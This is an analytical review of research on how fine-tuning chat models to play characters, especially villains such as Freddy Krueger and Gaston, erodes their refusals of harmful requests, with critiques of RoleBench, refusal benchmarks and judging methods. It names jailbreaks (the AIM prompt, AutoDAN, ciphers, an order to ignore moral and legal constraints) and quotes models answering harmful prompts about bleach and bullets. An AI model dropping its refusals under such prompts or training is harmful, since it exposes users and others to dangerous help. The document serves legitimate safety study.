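# Safety loss from fine-tuning language models to play villains and morally ambiguous characters

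## How a model is trained to play a character and how its refusals are tested

Role-play fine-tuning further trains a chat model on replies in a character's voice, so that the model speaks as that character by default. Developers use it for game characters, chat companions and imitations of figures from film and fiction. Before this training, the chat models already decline most requests for help with violence, fraud or self-harm. In experiments since 2025, role-play fine-tuning has weakened those refusals even when the training replies were correct answers to innocent questions, and usually more for villains than for kindly characters.

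### How refusals get into a model

A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which does not teach it to refuse requests. A second round of training makes the model into an assistant. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) identifies the two usual methods as instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns to produce answers that people prefer.

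Developers train a model to refuse in the same way. They collect requests for harmful help, pair each with a reply that declines or offers something safe, and train on the pairs. This safety fine-tuning blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), but it also causes false refusals, in which the model refuses a harmless request. Meta's Llama models, which are used in many of the character experiments, show this trade-off. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a larger share of safety data greatly improved the handling of risky prompts but also increased false refusals. These stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data in use, but were much more common on borderline prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an example of a borderline prompt, which asks how to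 steal the spotlight from a best friend "who always acts like the main character".

A refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and it sits in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts those weights again. The developer supplies $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's message $u_i$, and the reply the model should give, $a_i$. With $\theta$ for the starting weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change, Qi and colleagues write the goal as

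$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

Fine-tuning looks for the change in weights that makes the target replies most probable. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a pirate's "matey" counts toward it along with the facts. The training objective has no term for requests outside the dataset. If the easiest way to make the target replies likely also makes refusals less likely, the objective does not penalize that change, and the developer finds out only by testing.

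### What the training data looks like

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoleBench, the dataset used in several of the character experiments. One entry casts the model as Dr. Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist, and asks for the length of a list that contains an apple, a banana and a cherry. The target reply opens with "Three, my dear", names the fruits, and ends with "Quite the charming little selection of fruits, isn't it?" Another entry casts the model as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, and asks it to sort five numbers. The target reply sorts them correctly and adds that "no one sorts like Gaston". A filter for dangerous content would flag neither entry, and a developer could reasonably expect such data to change how the model talks but not what it is willing to do.

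To choose the characters, Wang and colleagues gathered 916 English film and television scripts and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which main characters a reader could recognise from their words alone. They ended up with 95 English characters and picked five Chinese ones by hand. The English characters include Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, as well as Stephen Hawking and a cartoon unicorn. Each character's profile contains a short description, any catchphrases, and dialogue from the script. GPT-4 wrote the English descriptions and catchphrases, and the researchers checked them.

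For general questions, the researchers sampled 1,500 English instructions from existing datasets and had GPT-4 answer them as each character. The prompt included the character's description and catchphrases, plus the five script exchanges that best matched the question. For character-specific questions, such as what Peter Parker learned about power and responsibility, the cheaper GPT-3.5 read pieces of a character's profile and wrote each question and answer together, with a confidence rating. The researchers dropped the least confident 30%, then removed about two thirds of the rest as near-duplicates. The finished set has 168,093 samples, with roughly 1,500 general and 200 specific questions for each English character, so most of the data is unrelated to the character's own story. Reviewers who read 100 samples from each part found that every reply addressed its question and that 84% reflected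 the character's style and personality.

A stronger model wrote the replies in RoleBench, which is a fairly typical approach. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions scripts, novels and live role-play sessions as the other common sources.

The way role-play data is cleaned may partly explain why training on harmless-looking data makes models refuse less often. Wang and colleagues deleted replies that broke off, opened with the character's name, revealed the model to be an AI, or declined to answer. This is sensible for role-play, since "As a language model" ruins the illusion. But the last two are also marks of a standard refusal, so a model trained on the remaining data sees well over a thousand questions per character and hardly ever a character who says no. (The filter was not perfect. In one reply printed as valid, Stifler, the lout of the *American Pie* films,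 swears at a question about the boiling point of water and does not answer it.) Wang and colleagues measured only role-play and did not test whether the deletions affect refusals. They did warn that role-play can lead to jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training, and they advised users of their models to add moderation filters.

RoleBench scores role-play with Rouge-L, which compares a model's reply with a reference reply by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reply, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "the list has three items" and the reply is "three items, my dear", the longest shared sequence is "three items". Precision is then 2/4,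 recall is 2/5, and the score is 0.44, which papers report as 44.

The researchers choose the reference answer according to what they want to measure. For the RAW score, they compare the model's reply with a plain answer to a general question, and for CUS, with an in-character answer to the same question. For SPE, they use reference answers to character-specific questions to test what the model knows about the character. All three scores reward wording shared with the reference answer, which is only a rough measure of character fidelity, or how closely a model's words and conduct match the character's.

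### A character in the prompt or in the weights

A developer can also describe the character in the system prompt without changing the model's weights. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The prompt gave the character's name and profile, asked for full imitation of the speaking style, and told the model to hide that it was an AI and to avoid being "too formal or polite". With this prompt, the average of RAW and SPE rose from 19.62 to 21.49. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each of the 95 English characters raised the average to 27.32. Wang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning had a similar advantage in character knowledge, measured by SPE. LLaMA-7B, an older and smaller model, scored 38.1 after fine-tuning, while GPT-4 scored 32.3 with a prompt.

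Prompts can weaken refusals too. When Zhao and colleagues added to the character description an order to answer everything, "ignoring religious, moral, and legal constraints", the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful questions fell from 91.40% to 63.30%. They give no refusal figure for the character description by itself, so it is unclear how much the character contributed to the drop. Earlier studies reviewed in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that negative personas in the prompt significantly raised toxic output, while positive personas gave only limited protection. In the experiments of *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reacted less to persona prompts than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

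A character trained into a model is more persistent than one set by a prompt. A prompt works only while it stays in the conversation, and a later message may talk the model out of it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained 11 assistant personas, including a sarcastic one and a malicious one, into three small open models. The trained personas held up better than system prompts against messages that tried to break the role-play. Developers train characters for this persistence, but if training also removes a refusal, that loss will presumably persist too, whatever the later prompt.

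Games are one market for role-playing models. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes models developed for games by the GameMind Lab of Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The models are meant to stay in character without carefully tuned prompts, memorize the game's fictional world, and run on a single consumer graphics card. To create training data, the lab had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, play 25 characters from a novel and its setting in conversations with simulated players.

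A model can be trained to play a character with full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 32 trains only about 262,000. Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments with both methods, using rank 32 for LoRA. According to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, models trained with LoRA easily learned dialogue format and profile-following but absorbed little of the fictional world, and the lab settled on full-parameter training. LoRA limits how much training can change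 a model, but it can still change the model's refusals.

### Counting refusals

Researchers test whether the trained model still refuses harmful requests by sending it a fixed list of them. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions. HEx-PHI, from Qi and colleagues, has 330, with 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 16,851 prompts and had crowdworkers label the answers across 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse. Zhao and colleagues used all of AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and a random sample of the harmful questions in BeaverTails.

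The refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines, and a higher rate counts as safer. Zhao and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-4o each request and reply and asking, yes or no, whether the reply explicitly rejected the question. Before any character training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 98.46% of AdvBench (512 of 520), 95.33% of HEx-PHI and 91.40% of the BeaverTails sample. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%, which is why Meta tracks false refusals as well as harmful answers.

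A reply that doesn't refuse may still give the user no help in causing harm. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two replies from Batman's enemy the Joker, one giving detailed instructions for making a bomb and the other explaining his villainous philosophy. Zhao and colleagues describe a less clear case. A user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, and the model fine-tuned to play Gaston laughed and replied, "No one drinks like Gaston!" The reply is callous and omits a warning that the user may badly need, but it contains no usable help. A yes-or-no test for refusal would still put it in the same category as the bomb instructions.

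Let $R$ be the share of requests that a model refuses, $H$ the share that it answers with usable harmful help, and $N$ the share that gets any other reply, such as Gaston's laugh. These shares add up to 1, so $H = 1 - R - N$. A refusal rate of 80% means that at most 20% of the replies are harmful help, and possibly far fewer. $N$ could be largest for villains, because they are trained to reply with bluster and menace.

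Some studies use finer measures. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5 and reported the share that scored 5, which should distinguish replies that give harmful instructions from those that only boast. Ji and colleagues had people judge each question and answer together and rank harmlessness separately from helpfulness. By their standard, an accurate guide to making methamphetamine is both helpful and extremely harmful.

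Some developers have also moved away from the outright refusals that refusal tests measure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely can, with a partial answer or a safer suggestion where a full answer would do harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research toward explanations and alternatives. Even the original Llama model's reply to the bleach question fits this pattern. It explains that bleach can kill and points to the emergency services, but it never rejects the question, so a strict judge would have to mark it as a failure to refuse.

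A model can also refuse while staying in character. When asked where to buy steroids, the standard Llama 3.1 8B replied "I can't help with that." The version that Maiya and colleagues had trained to be sarcastic teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and pointed to legal supplements instead. They count that reply as a refusal too.

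## Ninety-five characters trained one at a time

In RoleBench, all 95 English characters answer the same 1,500 general questions, which makes it well suited to comparing them. Zhao and colleagues trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on one character's replies, and tested every copy on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The original model refused 98.46% of these requests (all but 8), while the trained copies refused an average of 74.78% (all but about 131).

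This took very little training. Each model went through its character's data once, in batches of 32. With roughly 1,700 examples per character, that probably means around 50 weight updates.

The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32 (RAW from 20.47 to 27.66, SPE from 18.77 to 26.98), but this is weaker evidence of good acting than it looks. Zhao and colleagues left out CUS, the score for speaking style, because each of their models played only one character. SPE is the only remaining score that compares the model's wording with the character's, and it mainly tests knowledge.

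Rouge-L also depends on the length of the reply. If the reference answer has 20 words, a 100-word reply that contains all of them in order has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A 30-word reply that contains 15 of them in order scores 0.60. RoleBench replies average about 30 words, according to Wang and colleagues, while chat models tend to write much longer replies. A model that learned only to be brief from RoleBench would therefore probably score higher. Zhao and colleagues also cut training replies off at 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, but replies this short can't have reached the limit often.

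### Three models and two training methods

Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they trained the 95 models with full-parameter fine-tuning or with LoRA. They used both methods for ten of the characters, which averaged 76.40% on AdvBench after full-parameter training and 87.75% after LoRA. The 74.78% figure for all 95 therefore most likely comes from full-parameter training.

They also trained the ten characters into two other small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and Gemma-2-9B-it from Google. The table gives average refusal rates over AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, with the loss in percentage points in brackets. The trained models all had plain supervised fine-tuning, with no measure to protect their refusals.

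| Model | Before training | After full-parameter training | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06% | 72.97% (22.09) | 83.32% (11.74) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31% | 81.31% (13.00) | 82.96% (11.35) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10% | 91.44% (6.66) | 85.69% (12.41) |

Refusals fell in every combination, so the effect is not specific to Llama. Under full-parameter training, the size of the loss depended heavily on the model. Llama, which was used for the 95-character experiment, lost more than three times as much as Gemma. Llama's loss was 22 points on each of the three benchmarks, although they differ in wording and in the kinds of harm they cover.

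Under LoRA the three models lost almost the same amount, between 11 and 12.5 points. For Llama that was about half the loss from full-parameter training, as one would expect from a method that changes far fewer numbers, but Gemma lost nearly twice as much under LoRA. Zhao and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They attached the LoRA matrices to only two parts of the attention layers, but trained them at a rate of 0.0001, ten times the 0.00001 used for full-parameter training. Gemma's role-play score also rose a little more under LoRA (to 29.44, against 28.58), which fits the idea that LoRA at these settings trained Gemma harder. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that LoRA is the safer choice for a given model.

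The Llama results are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between refusals and role-play. Under LoRA, Llama's role-play score rose by 6.12 points and its refusal rate fell by 11.74. Under full-parameter training, the score rose by 5.12 and the refusal rate fell by 22.09, so the larger drop in refusals came with no additional gain in role-play.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the ten character models with five published jailbreaks, which are a harder test than direct requests. The AIM prompt, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", is an instruction to pursue goals by any means and ignore ethics. The original Llama model refused all 100 requests that came with this prompt, and after full-parameter character training it refused 53.2%. Against AutoDAN, which evolves natural-sounding prompts with a genetic algorithm, refusals fell from 100% to 29.9%. Refusal rates stayed much higher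 after LoRA training, at 92.6% against AIM and 81.3% against AutoDAN.

Some results moved in the opposite direction. Gemma's refusals of requests written in a cipher rose from 25.0% to 77.5% after full-parameter training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that character training had damaged the models' ability to read encoded text. If so, the apparent improvement in safety reflects a loss of skill. That explanation is still puzzling, because a model that can't decode a request can't detect anything in it to refuse.

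### Who the ten characters are

To pick the ten, Zhao and colleagues sorted all 95 characters by whether their personality and behaviour were mostly positive, mostly negative, or too complex to classify. They then randomly drew four from the positive group, four from the negative group and two from the complex group.

The positive characters are D'Artagnan from *The Three Musketeers*, Stephen Hawking, a shrewd monarch called Queen Catherine, and Caesar, the chimpanzee who leads the revolt in the recent *Planet of the Apes* films. The negative ones are Freddy Krueger, Gaston, the wisecracking mercenary Deadpool, and Dr. Frank-N-Furter, the mad scientist of *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*. The complex ones are Stifler and Jack, a five-year-old boy who has spent his whole life locked in one room with his mother.

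Zhao and colleagues concede that some of these labels may be inaccurate, and a few are easy to dispute. They describe Jack as innocent, curious and resilient, with no bad conduct, so he is complex only in the sense that his situation is unusual. As evidence against Frank-N-Furter, they cite wild parties, grotesque experiments and "the subversion of traditional moral concepts", but they don't mention that he commits murder in the film. They portray Deadpool as a man who enjoys suffering and would readily hurt the innocent, though many filmgoers would call him an antihero. Stifler is the most clearly morally ambiguous character in the set. He bullies a classmate and nearly wrecks a friend's engagement, but then recovers the wedding ring.

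In the text of the paper, Zhao and colleagues give refusal rates after training for four of the ten:

| Character | Label | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger | negative | 23.5% |
| Gaston | negative | 44.7% |
| Stephen Hawking | positive | 88.9% |
| Queen Catherine | positive | 94.0% |

They plot the other six only as bars in a chart and do not discuss Stifler or Jack. In the chart's caption, they mention two kinds of character, "negative or antagonistic" and "positive or neutral", with no separate group for the complex ones. The experiment therefore offers little evidence on whether moral ambiguity carries its own risk.

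They also don't name the benchmark behind these rates, which matters because the original model's rate differed between benchmarks. The rates probably come from the BeaverTails sample, where the original Llama model refused 91.4% of prompts. All four rates are possible with that sample's 1,000 prompts, but Gaston's 44.7% is impossible on AdvBench, where 232 refusals out of 520 would be 44.6% and 233 would be 44.8%. It is impossible on HEx-PHI's 330 requests for the same reason.

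From that baseline, Freddy's model lost 67.9 points and Gaston's lost 46.7. Hawking's lost 2.5 points, and Queen Catherine's gained 2.6. With 1,000 prompts, differences of two or three points could be partly chance, so training on the two positive characters may not have lowered scores on this benchmark.

Across all ten characters, the Llama models refused 69.31% of the BeaverTails sample after full-parameter training and 78.77% after LoRA. These averages imply that the remaining six characters averaged roughly 74% if the four published rates come from full-parameter training, or roughly 89% if those four rates come from LoRA. Either way, the six averaged much closer to Hawking's rate than to Freddy's, even though they include Deadpool and Frank-N-Furter.

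### Do more villainous characters lose more?

Zhao and colleagues write that "the more villainous a character, the greater the deterioration in safety performance", and they call the correlation clear. But they give no correlation coefficient, and they could hardly have calculated one for degrees of villainy, because they used three labels and never measured degree. The only support in the published rates for the claim that safety falls as villainy increases is that the model playing Freddy, who murders children, refused less often than the one playing Gaston, who is vain and raises a mob.

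The evidence is better, but still weak, for the coarser claim that negative characters lose more safety than positive ones. Both negative characters in the table refused less often than both positive ones, but this would happen by chance one time in six if the labels were irrelevant. The four were also picked from the ten as illustrations, and there is no mention of training any character more than once to measure how much the rate varies between runs.

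The models trained on Gaston and Hawking ended up 44 points apart, even though they shared a starting model, a training recipe and 1,500 questions. Chance variation between training runs seems unlikely to produce a gap that large. Something about the characters' replies mattered, though not necessarily their morals.

The amount of data is probably not the answer. Asking 95 characters 1,500 questions each would give 142,500 samples, and RoleBench contains 140,225 general samples in English, so few characters can be missing many. The character-specific part could vary more, because Wang and colleagues generated its questions from each character's script, and scripts differ in length. But they set a minimum of 400 candidate questions per character before filtering, and their procedure stopped at about 500, so these differences should be modest too.

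Tone is a much more serious rival explanation. Gaston brags and sneers, while Hawking explains things patiently in complete sentences, much as a chat assistant does, so training on Gaston's replies changes the model's usual style far more than training on Hawking's. Standard refusals are formal, polite and impersonal. If training makes the model less likely to write that way in general, it could also make refusals less likely without teaching the model anything about villainy. On this account, models trained on Freddy and Gaston lose more safety because those characters sound less like the assistant.

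The same account could explain the safety losses among kind characters. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the general replies and told it, for every character, not to be "too formal or polite". The whole dataset therefore leans away from the style in which chat models refuse, though Hawking's part presumably does so less than most.

RoleBench includes polite villains and rude heroes, who could help separate the effect of a character's tone on safety from the effect of its morals. Hannibal Lecter and Hans Landa, the SS officer in *Inglourious Basterds*, are very courteous. Shrek and Gregory House, the misanthropic television doctor, are rude but do far more good than harm. Lecter's model should refuse less often than Shrek's if morals drive the safety loss, and more often if tone does. Zhao and colleagues trained a model for each of these characters, but they published only the average over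 all 95.

That average does make it unlikely that villains account for the whole loss. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many of the 95 characters they put in the negative group, but the average shows how many villains the drop would require. Suppose that the models of $v$ villains refused nothing at all after training, and that all the others refused exactly as often as the original. To match the measured average on AdvBench, $v$ would have to satisfy

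$$98.46\% \times \frac{95-v}{95} = 74.78\%,$$

which gives about 23 villains. That is nearly a quarter of the characters, even on the absurd assumption that every villain's model lost all of its refusals. If villains' models kept a quarter of their refusals, roughly as Freddy's did, about 30 of the 95 characters would have to be villains to produce the whole drop by themselves. If they kept half, roughly as Gaston's did, the number would be about 46. RoleBench has its share of killers, but it also has Abraham Lincoln, Sherlock Holmes and Peter Parker, and it would take a very broad definition of villainy to cover half the cast.

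The Po in the paper's title is the good-natured panda of *Kung Fu Panda*. Zhao and colleagues open with the example of a model that takes on his playful tone and uses it to excuse harmful behaviour.

Part of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from playing a character. Qi and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning on ordinary data with no character in it can also make models refuse less. A natural control would be a model trained with the same settings on plain answers to the same 1,500 questions. Zhao and colleagues did not train one, so their 24-point drop combines the effect of playing a character with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

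### What the judge counted as a refusal

All of these rates depend on GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgments of whether a response explicitly rejects the request, and Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. The test suits a request such as "write a phishing email", where a model either declines or starts writing. Many prompts are less clear-cut, and models playing villains may score worse on them for reasons that have little to do with harm.

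Gaston's boast about drinking bleach wouldn't help a poisoner, yet it would lower his refusal rate. Zhao and colleagues print the answer of another Gaston model, trained with SaRFT, the method they developed to preserve refusals. This answer calls the idea ridiculous, then warns that bleach would be extremely dangerous to the user's mother and is no joking matter. It sounds a little like Gaston and still gives the user the information that matters. They present it as the safe reply, but read literally, it answers the question and rejects nothing. If GPT-4o applied the definition of refusal strictly, it marked both the warning and the boast as failures. If it accepted warnings as rejections, the refusal rate measures something broader than its definition.

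In the example from Hawking's model, a user asks how to make bullets for a carbon-fibre gun they have just printed. The original Llama model refuses. After character training, the model answers that carbon fibre is a poor material for bullets and recommends steel or a specialised projectile material. The reply is short, dry and slightly muddled, and it doesn't sound like Hawking or any other character. It gives more practical help than Gaston's boast, but each counts as one failure to refuse.

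These two replies were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each type is, but they do show that models with equal refusal rates could do quite different amounts of harm. Refusal rates probably overstate the harm from villain models, which are more likely to bluster instead of helping or refusing than Hawking's model, whose voice is close to an assistant's.

The comparison between characters may hold despite this problem, even if the size of the gap does not. Gaston's model failed to refuse 55.3% of prompts and Hawking's failed to refuse 11.1%. Even if Hawking's model gave usable help on every prompt it didn't refuse, Gaston's would still be more harmful if it did so on more than a fifth of its own, even with harmless bluster for the rest. For Freddy's model, which failed to refuse 76.5%, the threshold is about one in seven.

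These models learned from replies of about 30 words, and the answer about bullets is only three sentences long. A reply that short can still do damage if it names the right chemical or drug dose, but it has little room for complete instructions. The original model might well have given fuller help in the few cases where it failed to refuse. A hint and a full recipe both count as one failure to refuse, so the refusal count doesn't measure how much dangerous detail the replies to the 131 unrefused requests contained.

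## Raising the share of villain dialogue in one training set

Comparing a model trained to play Freddy Krueger with one trained to play Stephen Hawking shows little about the effect of villainy alone, because the characters differ in far more than their morals. Tang and colleagues instead mixed many characters into one training set and varied the share of dialogue that came from villains. As that share rose from 0% to 50%, the trained model did steadily worse on test questions about offensiveness and bias, but steadily better on role knowledge, speaking style and playing uncooperative characters.

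### What the design holds constant

Tang and colleagues labelled 21 of RoleBench's 95 English characters as villains. They built six training sets of 25,458 examples each and trained LLaMA-3-8B on every set. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that they drew equally from all the characters in each group.

| Villain share | Villain examples | Other examples | Per villain | Per other character |
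|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25,458 | 0 | 344 |
| 10% | 2,545 | 22,913 | 121 | 310 |
| 20% | 5,091 | 20,367 | 242 | 275 |
| 30% | 7,637 | 17,821 | 364 | 241 |
| 40% | 10,183 | 15,275 | 485 | 206 |
| 50% | 12,729 | 12,729 | 606 | 172 |

All six sets had the same amount of data and nearly the same average text length, which ranged from 71.1 to 71.9 for questions and from 91.1 to 92.0 for replies (Tang and colleagues don't give the units). Even the model with no villains learned from 25,458 in-character replies, so any general effects of role-play training apply to all six models. The 0% model therefore serves as a control, and Zhao and colleagues lacked this kind of control. The villain dialogue comes from 21 characters, so one character's odd way of talking can't be mistaken for an effect of villainy.

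Tone could still explain the result, because villains probably sneer and threaten more on average. That explanation is weaker here, though, because each group contains both polite and rude characters.

The sets also differ in how evenly they cover the cast. In the 50% set, half of the dialogue comes from 21 villains, each with more than three times as many examples as any hero. One could test whether this concentration has its own effect by picking 21 of the other 74 characters at random and raising their share in the same steps. Tang and colleagues report no such test.

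The paper also doesn't report a score for LLaMA-3-8B before training, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety the model lost from training on villain-free dialogue. It is also unclear which version of the model was used. Meta gives the plain name to the version without assistant training and adds "Instruct" for the chat model. If the experiment started from the plain version, the model had few trained refusals to lose. The results would then show that villain dialogue teaches worse judgment than other dialogue does, not that it erodes safety training.

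### How large the changes were

Tang and colleagues plot the results without printing the values, so the chart's axes give only rough limits on how much the scores changed. The offensiveness axis runs from about 0.68 to 0.72 and the bias axis from 0.34 to 0.40, with higher scores meaning safer. Raising the share of villain dialogue from zero to half therefore probably lowered the offensiveness score by no more than about 0.04 and the bias score by no more than about 0.06. The axis for the role-play scores runs from 0.60 to 0.70.

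These changes are small, but Tang and colleagues describe a "consistent decline" in both safety scores. If that means a fall at every step, six scores would be in that order by chance one time in 720. This is better evidence of a graded effect than the four refusal rates that Zhao and colleagues published, even though Tang and colleagues mention no repeat runs.

The absolute scores are harder to trust than the direction of change. Tang and colleagues call the scores normalized but don't explain how they normalized them. If the scores are fractions of correct answers, the model scored below random guessing (about 0.50) on bias at every share of villain dialogue.

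Another result in the same paper adds to the doubt. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on all of RoleBench, the model scored 0.468 on offensiveness and 0.632 on bias. Villains are 22% of RoleBench's English cast, so one would expect scores between those of the 20% and 30% models. Instead, the offensiveness score was more than 0.2 below the chart's range, and the bias score was more than 0.2 above it. The full dataset is much larger, which may explain part of these gaps, but they are several times the size of the effect the experiment measured.

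### Judging harmful content and refusing to produce it

The safety scores come from *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a test of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. The questions come from existing datasets, school exams and ChatGPT, with people checking the ones ChatGPT wrote. The offensiveness questions cover threats, insults, sarcasm and other rude language, and the bias questions cover prejudice about race, gender, religion and the like. Models never have to decline a request in this test, so the villain-share experiment provides no evidence about refusal rates.

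Scores on this test don't always match how cautious a model is in conversation. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models extensively for safety, yet the 7-billion-parameter version answered only 48.9% of the English offensiveness questions correctly, slightly below the 49.5% expected from guessing. GPT-4 answered 86.9% correctly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends SafetyBench for assessing whether a model understands safety policies, and other tests for whether it acts on them. Zhang and colleagues report that their scores correlate with how safely models write, but a correlation across different models doesn't guarantee that a model that loses a few points in fine-tuning will write more harmful text.

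A villain-trained model could get an offensiveness question wrong for at least two reasons. It may have become worse at recognizing insults, or it may recognize the insult and answer as a villain would. The second would be a success at role-play, but a multiple-choice score doesn't distinguish it from the first. A general loss of skill at multiple-choice questions is less likely, because most of the role-play test has the same format and those scores went up.

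That test is *SocialBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which contains 500 characters and about 6,000 questions. In the role knowledge questions, the model has to pick a character's real line over versions with altered facts, such as a wrong place or time. In the style questions, the incorrect options have the wrong tone. The 606 negative social preference questions place an uncooperative character in a group conversation. The correct answer is the behaviour that fits the character, such as refusing to help, and the cooperative options count as wrong.

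A model that became more likely to give hostile answers would therefore gain points on negative social preference and could lose points on offensiveness. Part of the trade-off that Tang and colleagues describe may come from scoring this tendency as good acting on one test and as poor safety on the other. The gains in knowledge and style need another explanation, which Tang and colleagues don't offer. Perhaps villains have more distinctive voices, which would make their dialogue better practice at telling characters apart.

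Tang and colleagues also report scores for only two of SafetyBench's seven categories, offensiveness and bias, which they had singled out in an earlier comparison of models. They give no score for illegal activities, a category closer to what refusal tests measure.

### The comparison that pointed to villains

That earlier comparison covered nine chat models with no special role-play training: three sizes of Llama 2, three of Qwen, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tang and colleagues gave each model all seven SafetyBench categories and nine SocialBench measures. They then averaged each model's normalized scores into one number for safety, $\hat S$, and one for role-play, $\hat U$, and calculated the proportion

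$$P_S=\frac{e^{\hat S}}{e^{\hat S}+e^{\hat U}},\qquad P_U=1-P_S.$$

They read the results as a significant trade-off in every model. But the two proportions add up to 1 by definition, so one has to fall whenever the other rises, and any data would appear to show a trade-off. The proportions show which way a model leans. They depend only on the difference $\hat S-\hat U$, so a model that is excellent at both and a model that is hopeless at both can each come out at 50:50.

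Their next step is more informative. For every pairing of a role-play measure $i$ with a safety category $j$, they calculated how much the gap between the two scores varied across the nine models:

$$V_{ij}=\mathrm{Var}(\hat U_i-\hat S_j)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat U_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat S_j)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat U_i,\hat S_j).$$

Negative social preference had the largest $V_{ij}$ values with all seven safety categories, which Tang and colleagues took as a sign that villains are crucial to the trade-off. As the expanded formula shows, $V_{ij}$ is large when models that do well on one measure do badly on the other, but also when one measure varies a lot between models. Nine models from a handful of families were too few to tell which explanation was right. The comparison gave reason to suspect villains, and the villain-share experiment tested that suspicion directly.

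### Who counts as a villain

Tang and colleagues chose the 21 villains by hand for their "potential to generate biased or harmful content", so the result partly follows from how they selected the group. If they judged well, the villain group consists of characters likely to give harmful replies, whatever their morals, and it is not very surprising that training on more of those replies lowers safety scores.

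Most of the characters are easy to accept as villains. Many kill or try to, including Freddy Krueger, Hannibal Lecter, Jigsaw, John Doe of *Seven*, Jack Torrance of *The Shining*, Tom Ripley, Hans Landa, the vampires Lestat de Lioncourt and Klaus Mikaelson, the witch Mary Sibley, Frank-N-Furter, and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. The list also includes the fraudster Jordan Belfort, Gaston, Colonel Jessep of *A Few Good Men*, and Andrew Detmer, a bullied teenager whose new powers turn him violent.

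The other five are more doubtful:

- Rorschach, the vigilante in *Watchmen*, tortures criminals but dies because he won't help to cover up a mass murder.
- Travis Bickle, the taxi driver, plans an assassination and ends up shooting the men who exploit a child.
- Robert Angier, a magician in *The Prestige*, lets his rival hang after blaming him for his wife's death.
- Lucifer Morningstar is the Devil, but in his television series he helps the police solve murders.
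- Jackie Moon owns a struggling basketball team in a Will Ferrell comedy, and it is hard to see what he is doing on the list at all.

Some omissions are stranger. The full RoleBench cast listed by Wang and colleagues includes Bruno Antony, who strangles a stranger's wife in *Strangers on a Train*; Professor G.H. Dorr, whose gang tries to murder its landlady in *The Ladykillers*; the gangster Paul Vitti; and the bank robber John Dillinger. None of them is among the 21 villains, so their dialogue presumably counted as non-villain, even in the training set meant to have none. Wade Wilson (Deadpool) is missing too, although Zhao and colleagues put him in their negative group.

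The two studies otherwise agree on the ten characters that Zhao and colleagues labelled. Freddy, Gaston and Frank-N-Furter are villains in both, and none of the four positive characters or the two complex ones is among the 21. But Zhao and colleagues did not publish labels for the other 85 characters, and neither study reports checking how often independent labellers agreed.

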